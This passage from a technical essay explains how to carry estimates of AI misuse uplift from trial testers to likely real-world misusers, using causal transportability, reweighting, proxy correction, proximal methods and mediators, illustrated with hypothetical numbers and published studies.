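Epidemiologists and statisticians, including Stephen Cole, Elizabeth Stuart and Issa Dahabreh, derive the same formula from potential outcomes. Each person has two: Y(1), what would happen with AI access, and Y(0), what would happen without it. A trial reveals only one of them for each tester. The uplift for misusers is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among misusers.

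Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list five conditions for estimating the average potential outcomes in a target population:

1. A tester's observed outcome is their potential outcome under the condition they were in.
2. Testers with the same measured traits are comparable between the two arms of the trial.
3. Testers with any given traits could have ended up in either arm.
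4. People with the same measured traits would do equally well on average, under each condition, whether or not they took part in the trial.
5. Every combination of the necessary traits found in the target population had some chance of appearing in the trial.

A well-run randomised trial should meet the first three conditions. The fourth serves the same purpose as the missing arrow from S to Y, and Dahabreh and colleagues call it "strong and untestable" when researchers have no outcome data from the target population. The fifth is the overlap condition.

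Pearl compares S-admissibility with a slightly stronger form of the fourth condition, called S-ignorability, which requires each potential outcome to be independent of S among people with the same Z. He finds that the two conditions coincide when S and Z both precede treatment, so either can be used for a trait like skill. For variables that AI access changes, such as the stage of a task that a person reaches, S-admissibility can hold when S-ignorability fails. This is why Pearl's approach can use mediators that the standard formula cannot.

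The two traditions also disagree about how researchers should judge these assumptions. Pearl thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to do this for a complicated problem without a diagram. But users of potential outcomes draw diagrams too. In *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) use a type of graph that shows potential outcomes directly. They also point out that taking part in a study can itself change the outcome, which is easy to miss in either language. In one experiment they describe, everybody received a placebo, but only some people, chosen at random, had to give informed consent. Those who did not have to reported better sleep.

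Misuse trials may have larger effects of this kind. Few misusers would have the scheduled sessions and AI course of the 2025 laboratory trial, and a selection diagram needs an arrow from S to Y to represent these differences. If the schedule added the same number of percentage points to success with and without AI, the uplift estimate would still be correct. But if the course made AI access more useful, the trial would overstate uplift for people who never took such a course, and weighting testers by skill would not remove the error.

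The first condition also assumes that one person's access to AI doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a job-training trial whose control group studies materials borrowed from friends in the training group. Misusers might similarly share instructions that one of them got from an AI system. Some of the uplift would then go to people without access, and a trial of people working alone would not show it.

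### Which traits do researchers need to measure?

A trait matters for transporting uplift if it changes the size of the uplift and differs between the populations. Suppose misusers have more free time than testers, and free time adds 5 percentage points to everybody's chance of success, with or without AI. The two success rates calculated for misusers would each be 5 points too low, but the uplift would still be 14 points. Suppose instead that fluent English speakers gain more from the system, but fluency is equally common among testers and misusers at each level of skill. The trial already averages over fluency in the right proportions, so the estimate doesn't need to be adjusted for it.

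The phrase "at each level of skill" matters because fluency could be equally common in both populations overall but concentrated among skilled people in only one of them. In *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects*, Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023) state that the remaining effect modifiers must have the same distribution in both populations among people with the same values of the chosen traits.

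Adjusting for only a short list of traits can make an estimate much more precise. Rudolph and colleagues used data from the Moving to Opportunity trial, which randomly offered housing vouchers to families in American public housing. From the New York results, they estimated the effect of moving on adolescents' behavioural problems in Los Angeles. When they adjusted for every baseline trait, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.102 to 0.161. When they adjusted for only the two traits that they treated as both modifying the effect and differing between the cities, it ran from −0.040 to 0.029, about a quarter of the width. But in one of their simulations, using a short list roughly doubled the variance in samples of 1,000 or more.

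Reweighting introduces bias if the list of traits leaves out one that matters. The uplift trials provide little evidence about which traits change the size of the effect, so a researcher would have to choose the list for misusers mainly by judgement. This is a reason to publish the results for several lists.

Whether a trait counts as an effect modifier also depends on how researchers express the effect. In the main example, skill changes uplift in percentage points, but AI access doubles the success rate at both skill levels. The ratio is therefore 2 for both testers and misusers, whatever their mix of skill. Someone who knew this in advance could apply the ratio directly, but would still need the misusers' success rate without AI, 14%, to calculate how many extra successes to expect. Free time, by contrast, leaves the uplift at 14 points but changes the misusers' ratio from 28/14 to 33/19,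 or about 1.7.

Chandler and Ishak (2026), in *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem*, study this issue in decisions about which medicines a health system should fund. They warn especially about odds ratios, because a population's odds ratio can change with its mix of people even if the treatment multiplies everybody's odds by the same amount. For example, suppose AI access doubles everybody's odds of success, and 5% of low-skill people and 50% of high-skill people succeed without it. Among testers who are 20% high-skill, the overall success rate rises from 14% to about 21%, which is an odds ratio of 1.63 rather than 2. Several uplift studies report odds ratios, so someone could easily carry one over by mistake. It's safer to transport the success rates with and without AI, then calculate whichever measure the decision requires.

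### Who chooses to use AI?

Misusers may be more or less likely than testers to use AI when the choice is theirs. In a selection diagram, this difference is an arrow from S to X. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the arrow doesn't affect the transport of a treatment effect, because a trial assigns X at random, regardless of what people would have chosen. The number of harmful successes does depend on what people choose, so a forecast of harm also needs an estimate of how many misusers will use the system.

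Choice also causes trouble if researchers describe the target population using only people who already use AI, as an AI company might by studying the accounts it has banned. Suppose 60 of 100 misusers are highly skilled, and 40 of those 60 already use AI, compared with 10 of the 40 low-skill misusers. Existing users are then 80% high-skill, and the formula gives an uplift of 17 points. The correct figure for all 100 misusers is still 14.

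The 17 points may even be wrong for the existing users. Chiu and Dahabreh (2022), in *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizability and transportability analyses*, show that this shortcut can produce a number that is right for neither group. People who took up AI may differ in unmeasured ways from equally skilled people who didn't. They might be more patient, for example, and patience might increase their gains. Chiu and Dahabreh say the shortcut appears common in medical research, where investigators often describe their target population using records of patients already taking one of the drugs. Banned accounts may be the best data a company has, but they would leave out the misusers whom a new model might attract.

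### Three ways to calculate the estimate

With one two-valued trait, an analyst can apply the formula by hand. With many traits, or a trait with many values such as years of experience, some combinations will have few testers or none, so the analyst needs a statistical model. Dahabreh and colleagues describe three approaches, which all use traits, AI access and outcomes from the trial but only traits from the target population. This is attractive for studying misuse because nobody has to observe whether a misuser succeeded.

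The first approach is outcome regression. The analyst fits one model that predicts success from traits for testers with AI access, and another for testers without it. The analyst then applies both models to every person in a sample from the target population. The transported uplift is the average prediction with AI minus the average prediction without it. In the example, the models would predict 10% and 40% with AI and 5% and 20% without, so the averages for misusers would be 28% and 14%.

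The second approach is inverse-odds weighting. The analyst combines the testers and a sample from the target population in one file, then estimates the probability that a person with given traits is a tester. Each tester's weight is the probability of being from the target population divided by the probability of being a tester, given their traits. If the example's file contains 100 testers and 100 likely misusers, 20 testers and 60 misusers are high-skill, so each high-skill tester gets a weight of 60/20 = 3. The remaining 80 testers and 40 misusers are low-skill, so each low-skill tester gets a weight of 40/80 = 0.5.

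| Hypothetical testers | Number in each arm | Weight | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| High-skill | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The weighted success rate with AI is (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 3) / (40 × 0.5 + 10 × 3), or 14/50, which is 28%. Without AI it is 7/50, or 14%. If testers had unequal chances of receiving AI access, the analyst would also divide each weight by the tester's chance of being in their arm.

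The third approach combines the other two. It begins with the outcome model's average prediction for the target population, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors among the testers:

estimated success rate = average prediction in the target + weighted average of (actual − predicted) among testers

Suppose the analyst's model ignores skill and predicts that 16% of any group will succeed with AI, which is too low for misusers. Among the testers, the model's prediction is 6 points too high for low-skill people and 24 points too low for high-skill people. With the correct weights, the average correction is 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × 24 = 12 points, and adding it to 16% gives the right answer, 28%. Now suppose the model is right but the analyst weights everybody equally. The model's errors average zero at each skill level, so the correction is zero and the answer is again 28%.

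Statisticians call this approach doubly robust because the estimate can still be right if one of the two models is wrong. But if the analyst never measured an important trait, both models lack it, and the combined estimate will generally be wrong.

Frattini, Torkar and colleagues simulated a similar problem in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026). In their simulation, generative AI helped people find defects in code, but helped experienced people less. Inexperienced people were more likely to join the simulated experiment, as students are in real ones. About 175 of 1,000 simulated people took part, and the researchers repeated the exercise 50 times. The simple difference between the two arms greatly overstated the true benefit. Weighting and outcome regression both came close to the true benefit, but the weighted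 estimates varied much more. The researchers designed the simulation so that experience was the only trait that mattered and was measured, so the results show that the methods work under those conditions.

### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes an estimate depend heavily on a few testers. In the main example, the 20 high-skill testers carry 60% of the total weight. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

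(80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3)² / (80 × 0.5² + 20 × 3²) = 10,000 / 200 = 50

The 100 testers therefore provide roughly as much information about misusers as a trial of 50 misusers would. This approximation ignores that outcomes vary more in some groups than in others. The standard error of the transported uplift is about 12 percentage points, compared with 11 for a trial of 50 misusers and 6 for the original 8-point estimate. A 95% confidence interval around the transported uplift of 14 points would run from about −10 to 38, so the corrected estimate may be of little use even if it is unbiased.

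To narrow the interval to ±5 points, the researchers would need about 2,300 testers with the same mix of skill. If 60% of the testers were high-skill, as among the misusers, about 900 would be enough. Recruiting to match the target therefore takes far fewer testers than reweighting afterwards, provided that the researchers can decide on a target before the trial begins.

The same calculation gives a rough sense of what existing trials could support. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 84% of the 153 participants scored 10 or lower on a 30-point scale of biology experience. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of likely misusers would score above 10. Participants who scored above 10 would then get a weight of about 3.8 and the rest about 0.5, and the effective sample size would be about 63. Only nine participants completed the three core tasks, so one or two successes among the more experienced participants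 could determine the reweighted result.

### When only summary figures exist

Researchers are unlikely to have data on the traits of individual misusers. A review of known cases might provide only a few summary figures, such as the share of offenders with scientific training. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, adapt a method called entropy balancing to settings where only summary figures are available. The analyst chooses the positive weights that are closest to equal while making the testers' weighted averages match the published figures.

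The solution gives each tester a weight proportional to exp(λz), where z is the trait and the analyst chooses λ so that the averages match. In the example, z is 1 for a high-skill tester and 0 for a low-skill one, and the published figure is 60%. The weighted average matches this figure when exp(λ) is 6, so a high-skill tester counts six times as much as a low-skill one. This is the same ratio as 3 to 0.5, so the transported uplift is again 14 points.

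Reweighting by two or more traits can give the wrong answer if it matches only the total for each trait, because the totals don't show how often the traits occur together. Suppose AI access adds 30 percentage points for people who have both skill and funding, and nothing for anybody else. A report states that half of misusers are skilled and half are well funded. If these are the same people, the uplift among misusers is 15 points. If no misuser has both, it is zero. Entropy balancing would give 7.5 points in both cases if skill and funding were unrelated among the testers, because its weights would leave them unrelated.

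According to Sheng and colleagues, the method gives the right answer in large samples if either the average outcome or the logarithm of the ratio between the two populations' trait frequencies is a linear function of the quantities that the analyst matched. They also propose a second method that allows other forms for the weights and tests whether the chosen form fits. But the number of published figures limits even a flexible method, so it would help if reports on misusers gave combinations of traits, such as the share who had both training and money.

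The published figures are also uncertain, and Sheng and colleagues include this uncertainty in their standard errors. If the 60% came from a random sample of 50 misusers, its standard error would be about 7 percentage points. That would contribute about 1 point of uncertainty to the uplift estimate, compared with 12 points from the trial itself. A more serious concern is that known cases are not a random sample, and people the authorities have caught may be less skilled than those they haven't.

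### The overlap condition

Overlap requires P(z) > 0 wherever P*(z) > 0, so any level of a trait found among misusers must also appear among the testers. The reverse is not required, because testers who resemble no misuser can receive a weight of zero.

The condition applies only to the traits the researcher needs for transport. Dahabreh and colleagues note that a trial may recruit in a single region and still inform decisions elsewhere, if location makes no difference once the researcher has accounted for other traits. The biological part of Amazon's trial excluded people with relevant degrees, which is harder to ignore because more training could easily change how much somebody gains from AI. Weighting the participants by education therefore couldn't produce an estimate for misusers with such degrees.

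Overlap can also fail in practice when a group is present but very small. If only two of the 100 hypothetical testers were highly skilled, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would fall to about 5.5. With one of the two in each arm, the estimated uplift among high-skill people could only be −100, 0 or 100 points.

When the traits of testers and misusers don't overlap at all, balancing weights often have no solution (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2025, *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*), so the analyst at least learns that something is wrong. Outcome regression can still produce an estimate. If testers had up to two years of laboratory experience and misusers had ten, the model would extend its line from two years to ten, and the ordinary confidence interval would be calculated as if the line stayed straight.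 An analyst therefore needs to compare the traits of the two populations before fitting the model, and to treat any estimate outside the testers' range as an assumption about people nobody tested.

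## When is a proxy for the relevant trait good enough?

The calculations so far assumed that researchers had measured skill. More often they have only a proxy, such as a degree, a quiz score or a person's own account of their experience. Nilsson, Björk and Bonander (2023), in *Proxy variables and the generalizability of study results*, explain that researchers may not fully observe the traits that affect both who joins a study and how they do in it, and may have only some related variables. Replacing the trait with a proxy in the transport formula can correct an estimate fully, correct it partly or make it worse.

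Pearl and Bareinboim show why with an imaginary trial in Los Angeles, whose results researchers want to apply in New York. The effect of the treatment depends on age, which nobody recorded in either city. The researchers do know people's language proficiency, which is related to age but doesn't itself affect the outcome. Proficiency differs between the cities. If this is because New Yorkers acquire language skills younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies in New York unchanged. If people acquire these skills at the same age in both cities, and New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting for age.

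Both explanations fit the same data, however large the samples, but they require different formulas. To choose between them, a researcher has to know why proficiency differs.

### What has to match

Write W for the proxy and Z for the trait, as before. Among misusers with a given value of W, the success rate is:

P*(y | do(x), w) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | w)

This is an average of the success rates at each level of skill, weighted by how common each level is among misusers with that value of W. The proxy doesn't appear in the first term because it doesn't itself affect the outcome. The proxy is therefore good enough to replace the trait if P*(z | w) = P(z | w), meaning a given score implies the same chance of being highly skilled in both populations. The trial's results at each value of W then apply to misusers.

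It's easy to confuse P(z | w), the chance that a person with a given score has a given level of skill, with P(w | z), the chance that a person with a given level of skill gets a given score. For example, a medical test might detect 80% of cases both in a hospital and among the general public, so P(w | z) is the same. But a positive result is more likely to be correct in the hospital, where more people are ill, so P(z | w) is different.

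In the hypothetical trial, 20% of testers and 60% of likely misusers are highly skilled, and the uplift is 8 points for testers and 14 for misusers. Suppose the researchers didn't measure skill but have a proxy that is positive for 80% of high-skill people and 20% of low-skill people.

| Hypothetical testers | Share of testers | Highly skilled | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
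| Positive on W | 32% | 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| Negative on W | 68% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.8% | 5.9 points |

Suppose the researchers learn that 56% of misusers are positive on W. Reweighting the testers to match gives 0.56 × 12.5 + 0.44 × 5.9, or 9.6 points. Whether this estimate is right depends on why misusers are positive more often than testers.

| Why 56% of misusers are positive on W | Highly skilled misusers | Correct uplift |
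|---|---|---|
| W is more often positive, and each value of W implies the same chance of high skill as among testers | 31% | 9.6 points |
| The mix of skill is the same as among testers, but W is positive more often at a given level of skill | 20% | 8 points |
| W is positive as often at each level of skill as among testers, but more misusers are highly skilled | 60% | 14 points |

The researchers would see identical data in all three situations.

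### When reweighting by the proxy is right

P(z | w) can match by design. Suppose researchers give a quiz to 1,000 applicants and invite 100 of them to a trial. They invite more low scorers than high scorers but choose at random among people with the same score. At each score, invited and rejected applicants then have the same mix of skill, apart from chance. Reweighting by quiz score therefore gives the right answer for all 1,000 applicants, even if the quiz is a poor measure of skill. *Proxy variables and nonparametric identification of causal effects* (de Luna, Fowler and Johansson, 2017) also gives examples in which the conditions for using a proxy may hold by design, although its subject is confounding within a study.

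This guarantee doesn't extend to misusers. The researchers selected testers from the applicants by quiz score, but nobody selected misusers that way. The method would work only if a misuser with a low score were as likely to be highly skilled as an applicant with a low score. This condition would fail if, among people with the same score, skilled people were more likely to attempt harm, or if misusers had learned things that the quiz doesn't cover.

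### When only the proxy differs

Suppose that 20% of misusers are highly skilled, the same as among testers, but only 10% of misusers are positive on W. The proxy might be a degree, and misusers might have left education early whatever their ability. In a selection diagram:

S → W ← Z → Y

The arrows that meet at W block the path from S to Y unless the analyst adjusts for W. The testers' uplift of 8 points is therefore correct for misusers. Reweighting by W gives 0.1 × 12.5 + 0.9 × 5.9, or 6.5 points, which is 1.5 points too low.

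The calculation is wrong because it assumes that, as among testers, 5.9% of misusers without a degree and 50% of those with one are highly skilled. If 40% of high-skill misusers and 2.5% of low-skill misusers had degrees, the true shares would be 13% of those without a degree and 80% of those with one.

Su, Rytgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Proximal indirect comparison*, warn that adjusting for as many traits as possible to try to capture every effect modifier can create the same kind of error. A misuse study that records twenty background variables and weights by all of them would run this risk.

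### When the trait differs

The remaining possibility is that the proxy works equally well in both populations but misusers are more skilled than testers. Reweighting by W then raises the estimate from 8 points to 9.6, while the correct answer is 14.

The proxy weakens the correction in two ways. The share of highly skilled people differs between the populations by 40 percentage points, but the share who are positive on W differs by only 24. Uplift differs between the two skill levels by 15 points, but between the two values of W by only 6.6. Multiplying 24% by 6.6 gives the 1.6-point correction.

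When the trait and the proxy each have two values, the fraction of the gap that reweighting closes equals the square of their correlation among the testers. The correlation here is 0.51, so reweighting closes about 26% of the gap. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would close about four-fifths. One with a correlation of 0.7 would close only about half, although psychologists would be pleased with many questionnaires that correlate that well with what they are supposed to measure.

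A similar result holds for traits measured on a scale. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) considers a randomised study in which the proxy equals the trait plus unrelated random noise. It proves that:

estimated effect modification = true effect modification × Var(Z) / (Var(Z) + Var(noise))

If half the variation in a skill score is noise, uplift appears to change with skill only half as fast as it really does. The paper cautions that this doesn't always hold, because errors that depend on the treatment, for example, can bias the estimate in ways other than simply shrinking it.

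Shrinkage also makes effect modifiers harder to find. In the example, a trial that measured skill directly would need about 1,500 testers for an 80% chance of detecting that uplift differs between the two skill levels, while a trial with only the proxy would need about 4,200. The 2025 laboratory trial measured biology and AI experience by questionnaire, so its inconclusive results for those traits may be partly due to the questionnaires being imperfect proxies.

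The partial correction at least moves the estimate towards the right answer when the trait has two values, but it may not when the trait has more. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) makes a similar point about confounding: adjusting for a two-valued proxy generally reduces bias, but with more levels this appears to be guaranteed only if the relationships run consistently in one direction. Uplift might not follow such a pattern. Suppose partly trained people gain 20 points, while novices and experts gain 5, and the proxy is positive for 20% of novices, 50% of partly trained people and 80% of experts.

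| Hypothetical population | Novices | Partly trained | Experts | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 70% | 25% | 5% | 8.75 points |
| Likely misusers | 40% | 10% | 50% | 6.5 points |

Reweighting by W raises the estimate from 8.75 to 9.5 points, which is further from the truth. The misusers score higher because many of them are experts, but the calculation treats them as if many were partly trained.

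### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often the proxy is wrong, they can do better than reweight by it. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, sets out the method for confounders, adapting earlier work in epidemiology, and the same algebra serves for transport. Let ε be the share of high-skill people whom the proxy misses and δ the share of low-skill people whom it wrongly marks as positive. Then:

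P*(Z = 1) = (P*(W = 1) − δ) / (1 − ε − δ)

Both error rates are 20% in the example, so the share of highly skilled misusers is (0.56 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 60%.

The researchers also need success rates at each level of skill, although they don't know any individual tester's skill. Imagine 1,000 testers with AI access, of whom 160 succeed. Eighty of the successful testers are positive on W and 80 are negative. The same formula, applied to counts, gives:

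- high-skill testers: (320 − 0.2 × 1,000) / 0.6 = 200
- high-skill testers who succeed: (80 − 0.2 × 160) / 0.6 = 80

The success rate among high-skill testers with AI is therefore 80/200, or 40%. The other 80 successes come from the 800 low-skill testers, a rate of 10%. The same calculation for the group without AI gives 20% and 5%. With 60% of misusers highly skilled, the uplift is 14 percentage points, which is the correct value.

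With more levels of skill, the error rates form a matrix, each column of which shows how people at one level of skill divide among the possible scores. Multiplying by the inverse of this matrix turns the distribution of scores back into a distribution of skill. In the example:

| | Contribution of the share positive on W | Contribution of the share negative on W |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill share | 0.8 / 0.6 | −0.2 / 0.6 |
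| Low-skill share | −0.2 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.6 |

If ε and δ add up to 1, the proxy carries no information about skill and the inverse does not exist.

The method assumes that the proxy's errors depend only on skill. A quiz taken after testers started using the AI system could violate this assumption, since AI access might raise their scores. The late questionnaires in the 2025 laboratory trial carry a similar risk.

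Pearl warns that the correction is no substitute for accurate measurement, because estimates from noisy measurements vary much more from sample to sample. In the example, the correction in effect gives each W-positive tester a weight of 3.8 and each W-negative tester a weight of −0.33. The negative weight, which ordinary reweighting could never produce, means that a success by a W-negative tester lowers the estimate. With 50 testers in each arm, the standard error is about 17 points, compared with 12 if the researchers had measured skill itself. They would need about twice as many testers to get the same precision.

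Wrong error rates also bias the estimate, however large the trial. Sometimes we can detect the mistake because the result is impossible. If only 10% of misusers were positive on W, the formula would put the highly skilled share at (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.60, or −17%, so the error rates must differ among misusers. If 25% were positive, the formula would give 8%, which is plausible but could be just as wrong.

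Researchers can estimate error rates by measuring the trait properly in some of the testers, for example by giving a laboratory test to 50 people who have already answered a questionnaire. Pearl prefers estimates of P(w | z) to estimates of P(z | w) because he considers them more reliable and easier to carry between populations. A questionnaire may well work the same way wherever people fill it in, whereas P(z | w), here the chance that a high scorer is skilled, also depends on how common skill is. Even so, a check on testers gives only the testers' error rates. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) treats this as a separate transport problem. In its example, researchers had checked self-reported salt consumption against urine samples in one study, and the paper weights the people in that study to resemble the participants in a separate trial.

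### Using two proxies

A second proxy can sometimes replace the check. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derive conditions under which proxies of an unmeasured confounder are enough to recover a causal effect, with or without an external study of the errors. When two imperfect measures of one trait have unrelated errors, they can agree only because of the trait, so how closely they agree shows how accurate they are.

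Suppose testers take two quizzes with the same error rates, and luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other. The correlation between the quizzes, 0.26 in the example, then equals the squared correlation of either quiz with skill. Reweighting by one quiz would close that same fraction of the gap, so researchers could learn how weak their correction was without measuring skill.

Proximal causal inference goes further by avoiding the error rates altogether. Statisticians developed it for studies in which a hidden trait affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare. *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025) describes the pair of proxies it uses in that setting. One is related to the treatment only through the hidden trait and the measured ones, and the other is related to the outcome only through them. Su and colleagues adapted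 the approach to carrying effects between trials when nobody has measured an effect modifier. In terms of the misuse example, with V as the second proxy, their main conditions are:

1. AI access affects neither proxy.
2. Among testers of equal skill, V and W are unrelated.
3. Among testers of equal skill with the same AI access, V is unrelated to success.
4. People of equal skill are equally likely to have each value of W, whether they are testers or misusers.

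Both proxies must also be informative about skill, and transport still requires overlap and equal gains among equally skilled people. Su and colleagues say the conditions on the proxies generally can't be tested. The advantage is that V is needed only in the trial, so only W has to be known for the target population.

Suppose V is a practical test that 80% of high-skill testers pass and 5% of low-skill testers pass, and W is a degree with the same error rates as before. The researchers know neither set of rates. They see only this:

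| Hypothetical testers | Share of testers | Positive on W | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed V | 20% | 68% | 17 points |
| Failed V | 80% | 23% | 5.75 points |

They look for two numbers, h₁ for people with a degree and h₀ for people without one, that reproduce the uplift in both rows:

0.68 h₁ + 0.32 h₀ = 17

0.23 h₁ + 0.77 h₀ = 5.75

The solution is h₁ = 25 and h₀ = 0, a pair of numbers called a bridge function. Since 56% of misusers have a degree, their average uplift is 0.56 × 25 + 0.44 × 0 = 14 points. This calculation gives the right answer because the two numbers average to the right uplift at each level of skill: 0.8 × 25 = 20 points for high-skill people and 0.2 × 25 = 5 points for low-skill people. The numbers are not the average uplifts of people with and without a degree, since testers with a degree gain 12.5 points on average.

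Several groups of testers can do the work of V. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, prove that:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | E, x) P(W | E, x)† P*(W)

Here E labels the groups, and the dagger marks a generalised inverse, which solves the same kind of equations as those above. The calculation would be the same if the two rows of the table were two trial sites, provided the sites differed only in their mix of skill. Better equipment at one site, for example, would invalidate the calculation. The share of people with each value of W must also vary between sites in at least as many independent ways as there are levels of skill. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show that without this condition the data generally don't determine the answer.

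The condition is demanding because skill has more than two levels. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, study the related problem of predicting outcomes in a new population after a hidden trait has shifted. They also need at least as many source groups, and at least as many proxy values, as the trait has levels. If the trait is continuous, no finite number of groups is enough in general, although their method still adapted well in experiments with such a trait and only two groups.

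*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement on the proxy. Its example is an inspector who rates drone manufacturers but cannot tell some of them apart. The paper proves that predictions for a new manufacturer are still possible if the known ones are diverse enough, but only if the differences that matter for performance show up between the groups the inspector can distinguish. A degree doesn't distinguish a practising scientist from somebody who graduated twenty years ago and hasn't entered a laboratory since. If AI helps these two people differently, adding more trial sites won't make up for the proxy's failure to separate them.

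A long quiz might supply both proxies. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) splits a proxy into blocks, such as repeated measurements, and pairs each block in turn with the rest. Researchers could split a quiz into halves the same way, but a tester who was tired that day would do unusually badly on both halves, and one who cheated would do unusually well on both, so the errors would be related.

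There is little evidence yet that these methods give precise answers with real trials. *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (Xu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) applied them to two trials of a drug for preventing repeated premature birth. The drug cut the rate by 18.6 percentage points in the first trial, Meis, but made no clear difference in the later one, PROLONG. One explanation is that the women in Meis were at higher risk, perhaps because of a shorter cervix, which the analysis had to treat as unmeasured.

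Xu and colleagues first used the number of earlier premature births and the timing of a previous one as proxies. From the PROLONG data, they estimated that the drug should have lengthened pregnancies in Meis by 0.91 weeks. This was much closer to the observed 1.09 weeks than an estimate that adjusted only for measured traits, but its 95% interval ran from −1.18 to 2.99 weeks. When they replaced the number of earlier premature births with body mass index, the estimate became −0.40 weeks. They suspect that the proxies were too weak, even though these were medical records directly related to the outcome. A questionnaire in a misuse trial might easily be a weaker proxy.

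### Which proxies would work for misusers?

The conditions on W concern people who may be self-taught and may lie. In every row of the next table, the true uplift is 14 points and 60% of misusers are highly skilled. Only the proxy's behavior among misusers changes. The correction always uses the testers' error rates.

| Hypothetical misusers | Positive on W | Reweighted by W | Corrected for errors |
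|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy works as it does in testers | 56% | 9.6 points | 14 points |
| Many are self-taught, so only half of the skilled are positive | 38% | 8.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Half of the skilled people who would be positive hide it | 32% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Twice as many of the unskilled are positive because they exaggerate | 64% | 10.1 points | 16 points |

In the third row, misusers look exactly like testers on W, so neither method makes any adjustment at all.

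Credentials are the easiest proxy to check, and the one investigators are most likely to know about past offenders. But they miss self-taught people. A hobbyist with years of practice and no courses would not have met the minimum for the biological part of Amazon's trial, even though AI might help that person at least as much as it would help a student. Credentials are more useful where the course supplies the skill, because testers and likely misusers who took it may then have similar skills. That might be true of access to a particular piece of equipment, but probably not of programming, which so many people learn on their own.

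A practical screening test, such as a short laboratory exercise or a small hacking task, comes closest to measuring the skill itself. Self-taught people should pass about as often as equally skilled graduates. Supervision makes it hard to fake a high score, but applicants can easily fake a low one, and they have a reason to if a paid study accepts only novices. In that case, some of the trial's low scorers are more skilled than they appear, so the trial's P(z | w) would be wrong for misusers even if misusers and testers were otherwise alike.

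Self-rated AI experience is a weaker proxy. People rate themselves against those around them, so a programmer who uses chatbots every day might claim less experience than a student who uses them more than his friends do. What counts as experienced also changes from year to year, which amounts to an arrow from S to W if the data on misusers are more recent than the trial. People who learned by trial and error may underrate themselves because they don't know that what they do is unusual. Misusers might boast on a forum and play down their knowledge to the police, which would bias the estimate in opposite directions.

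Quizzes modelled on AI benchmarks, with fixed questions and a single right answer, are cheap, and some of their errors are known in advance. For example, someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. However, these quizzes favour people who learned the subject from textbooks, since a self-taught person may know how to do something without knowing its name. People who take the quiz unsupervised can also ask a chatbot, and if they do, the score reflects willingness to cheat as well as knowledge. For laboratory work, a quiz may also fail to measure the manual skill that success partly depends on.

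The larger obstacle is that researchers also need W for misusers. Nobody can give misusers a laboratory exercise or a quiz, so the best measures of skill are available only for testers. Researchers are more likely to know misusers' credentials and occupations, which are least informative about self-taught people. Proximal methods don't avoid this problem. A practical test can serve as V, but the variable known for misusers has to serve as W, and W must relate to skill in the same way in both populations. If only half of skilled misusers had degrees, the bridge function would give 0.38 × 25, or 9.5 points, the same wrong answer as the simpler correction.

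Researchers can test part of this assumption without access to misusers. They could recruit hobbyists and other self-taught people alongside students, give everyone the practical test, and compare how often equally skilled people in the two groups hold a degree or score well on a questionnaire. If the rates differed greatly, researchers would know not to apply the students' error rates to misusers, and would have a rough idea of the rates to use for self-taught people. This comparison would not show how misusers answer when they have a reason to lie.

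## How can a mediator carry an uplift estimate to another population?

Researchers may never learn how skilled or patient a misuser was, but an investigation might show how far the person got. Progress through a task can be a mediator, because AI access changes how far people get, which changes their chance of success. If misusers differ from testers only in ways that affect success through the mediator, researchers can transport an uplift estimate without identifying or measuring those differences.

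Suppose a task has a middle stage, M, and misusers have more patience, money and free time than testers. All of these help people reach the stage but make no difference afterwards. The selection diagram then has two parts:

X → M → Y

S → M

The only path from S to Y runs through M, so holding M fixed blocks it. Testers and misusers who have the same AI access and have reached the same stage then succeed equally often. M is therefore S-admissible, even though nobody has measured patience, money or free time.

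### The transport formula for a mediator

The derivation begins like the one for a trait:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

= Σm P(y | do(x), m, s*) P(m | do(x), s*)

= Σm P(y | do(x), m) P*(m | do(x))

Under S-admissibility, the testers' success rates can again replace the misusers'. Only the last term differs from the formula for a trait, where it was P*(z). AI access changes M, so here the term must remain P*(m | do(x)), the share of misusers who would reach the stage if given or denied AI access.

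The theorem that Pearl and Bareinboim prove for this case has two conditions:

1. M is S-admissible.
2. Researchers can work out P*(m | do(x)) from the data they have.

The formula doesn't require AI access to work entirely through M. If access also helps people after they reach the stage, the formula accounts for this by letting P(y | do(x), m) differ between the two arms of the trial.
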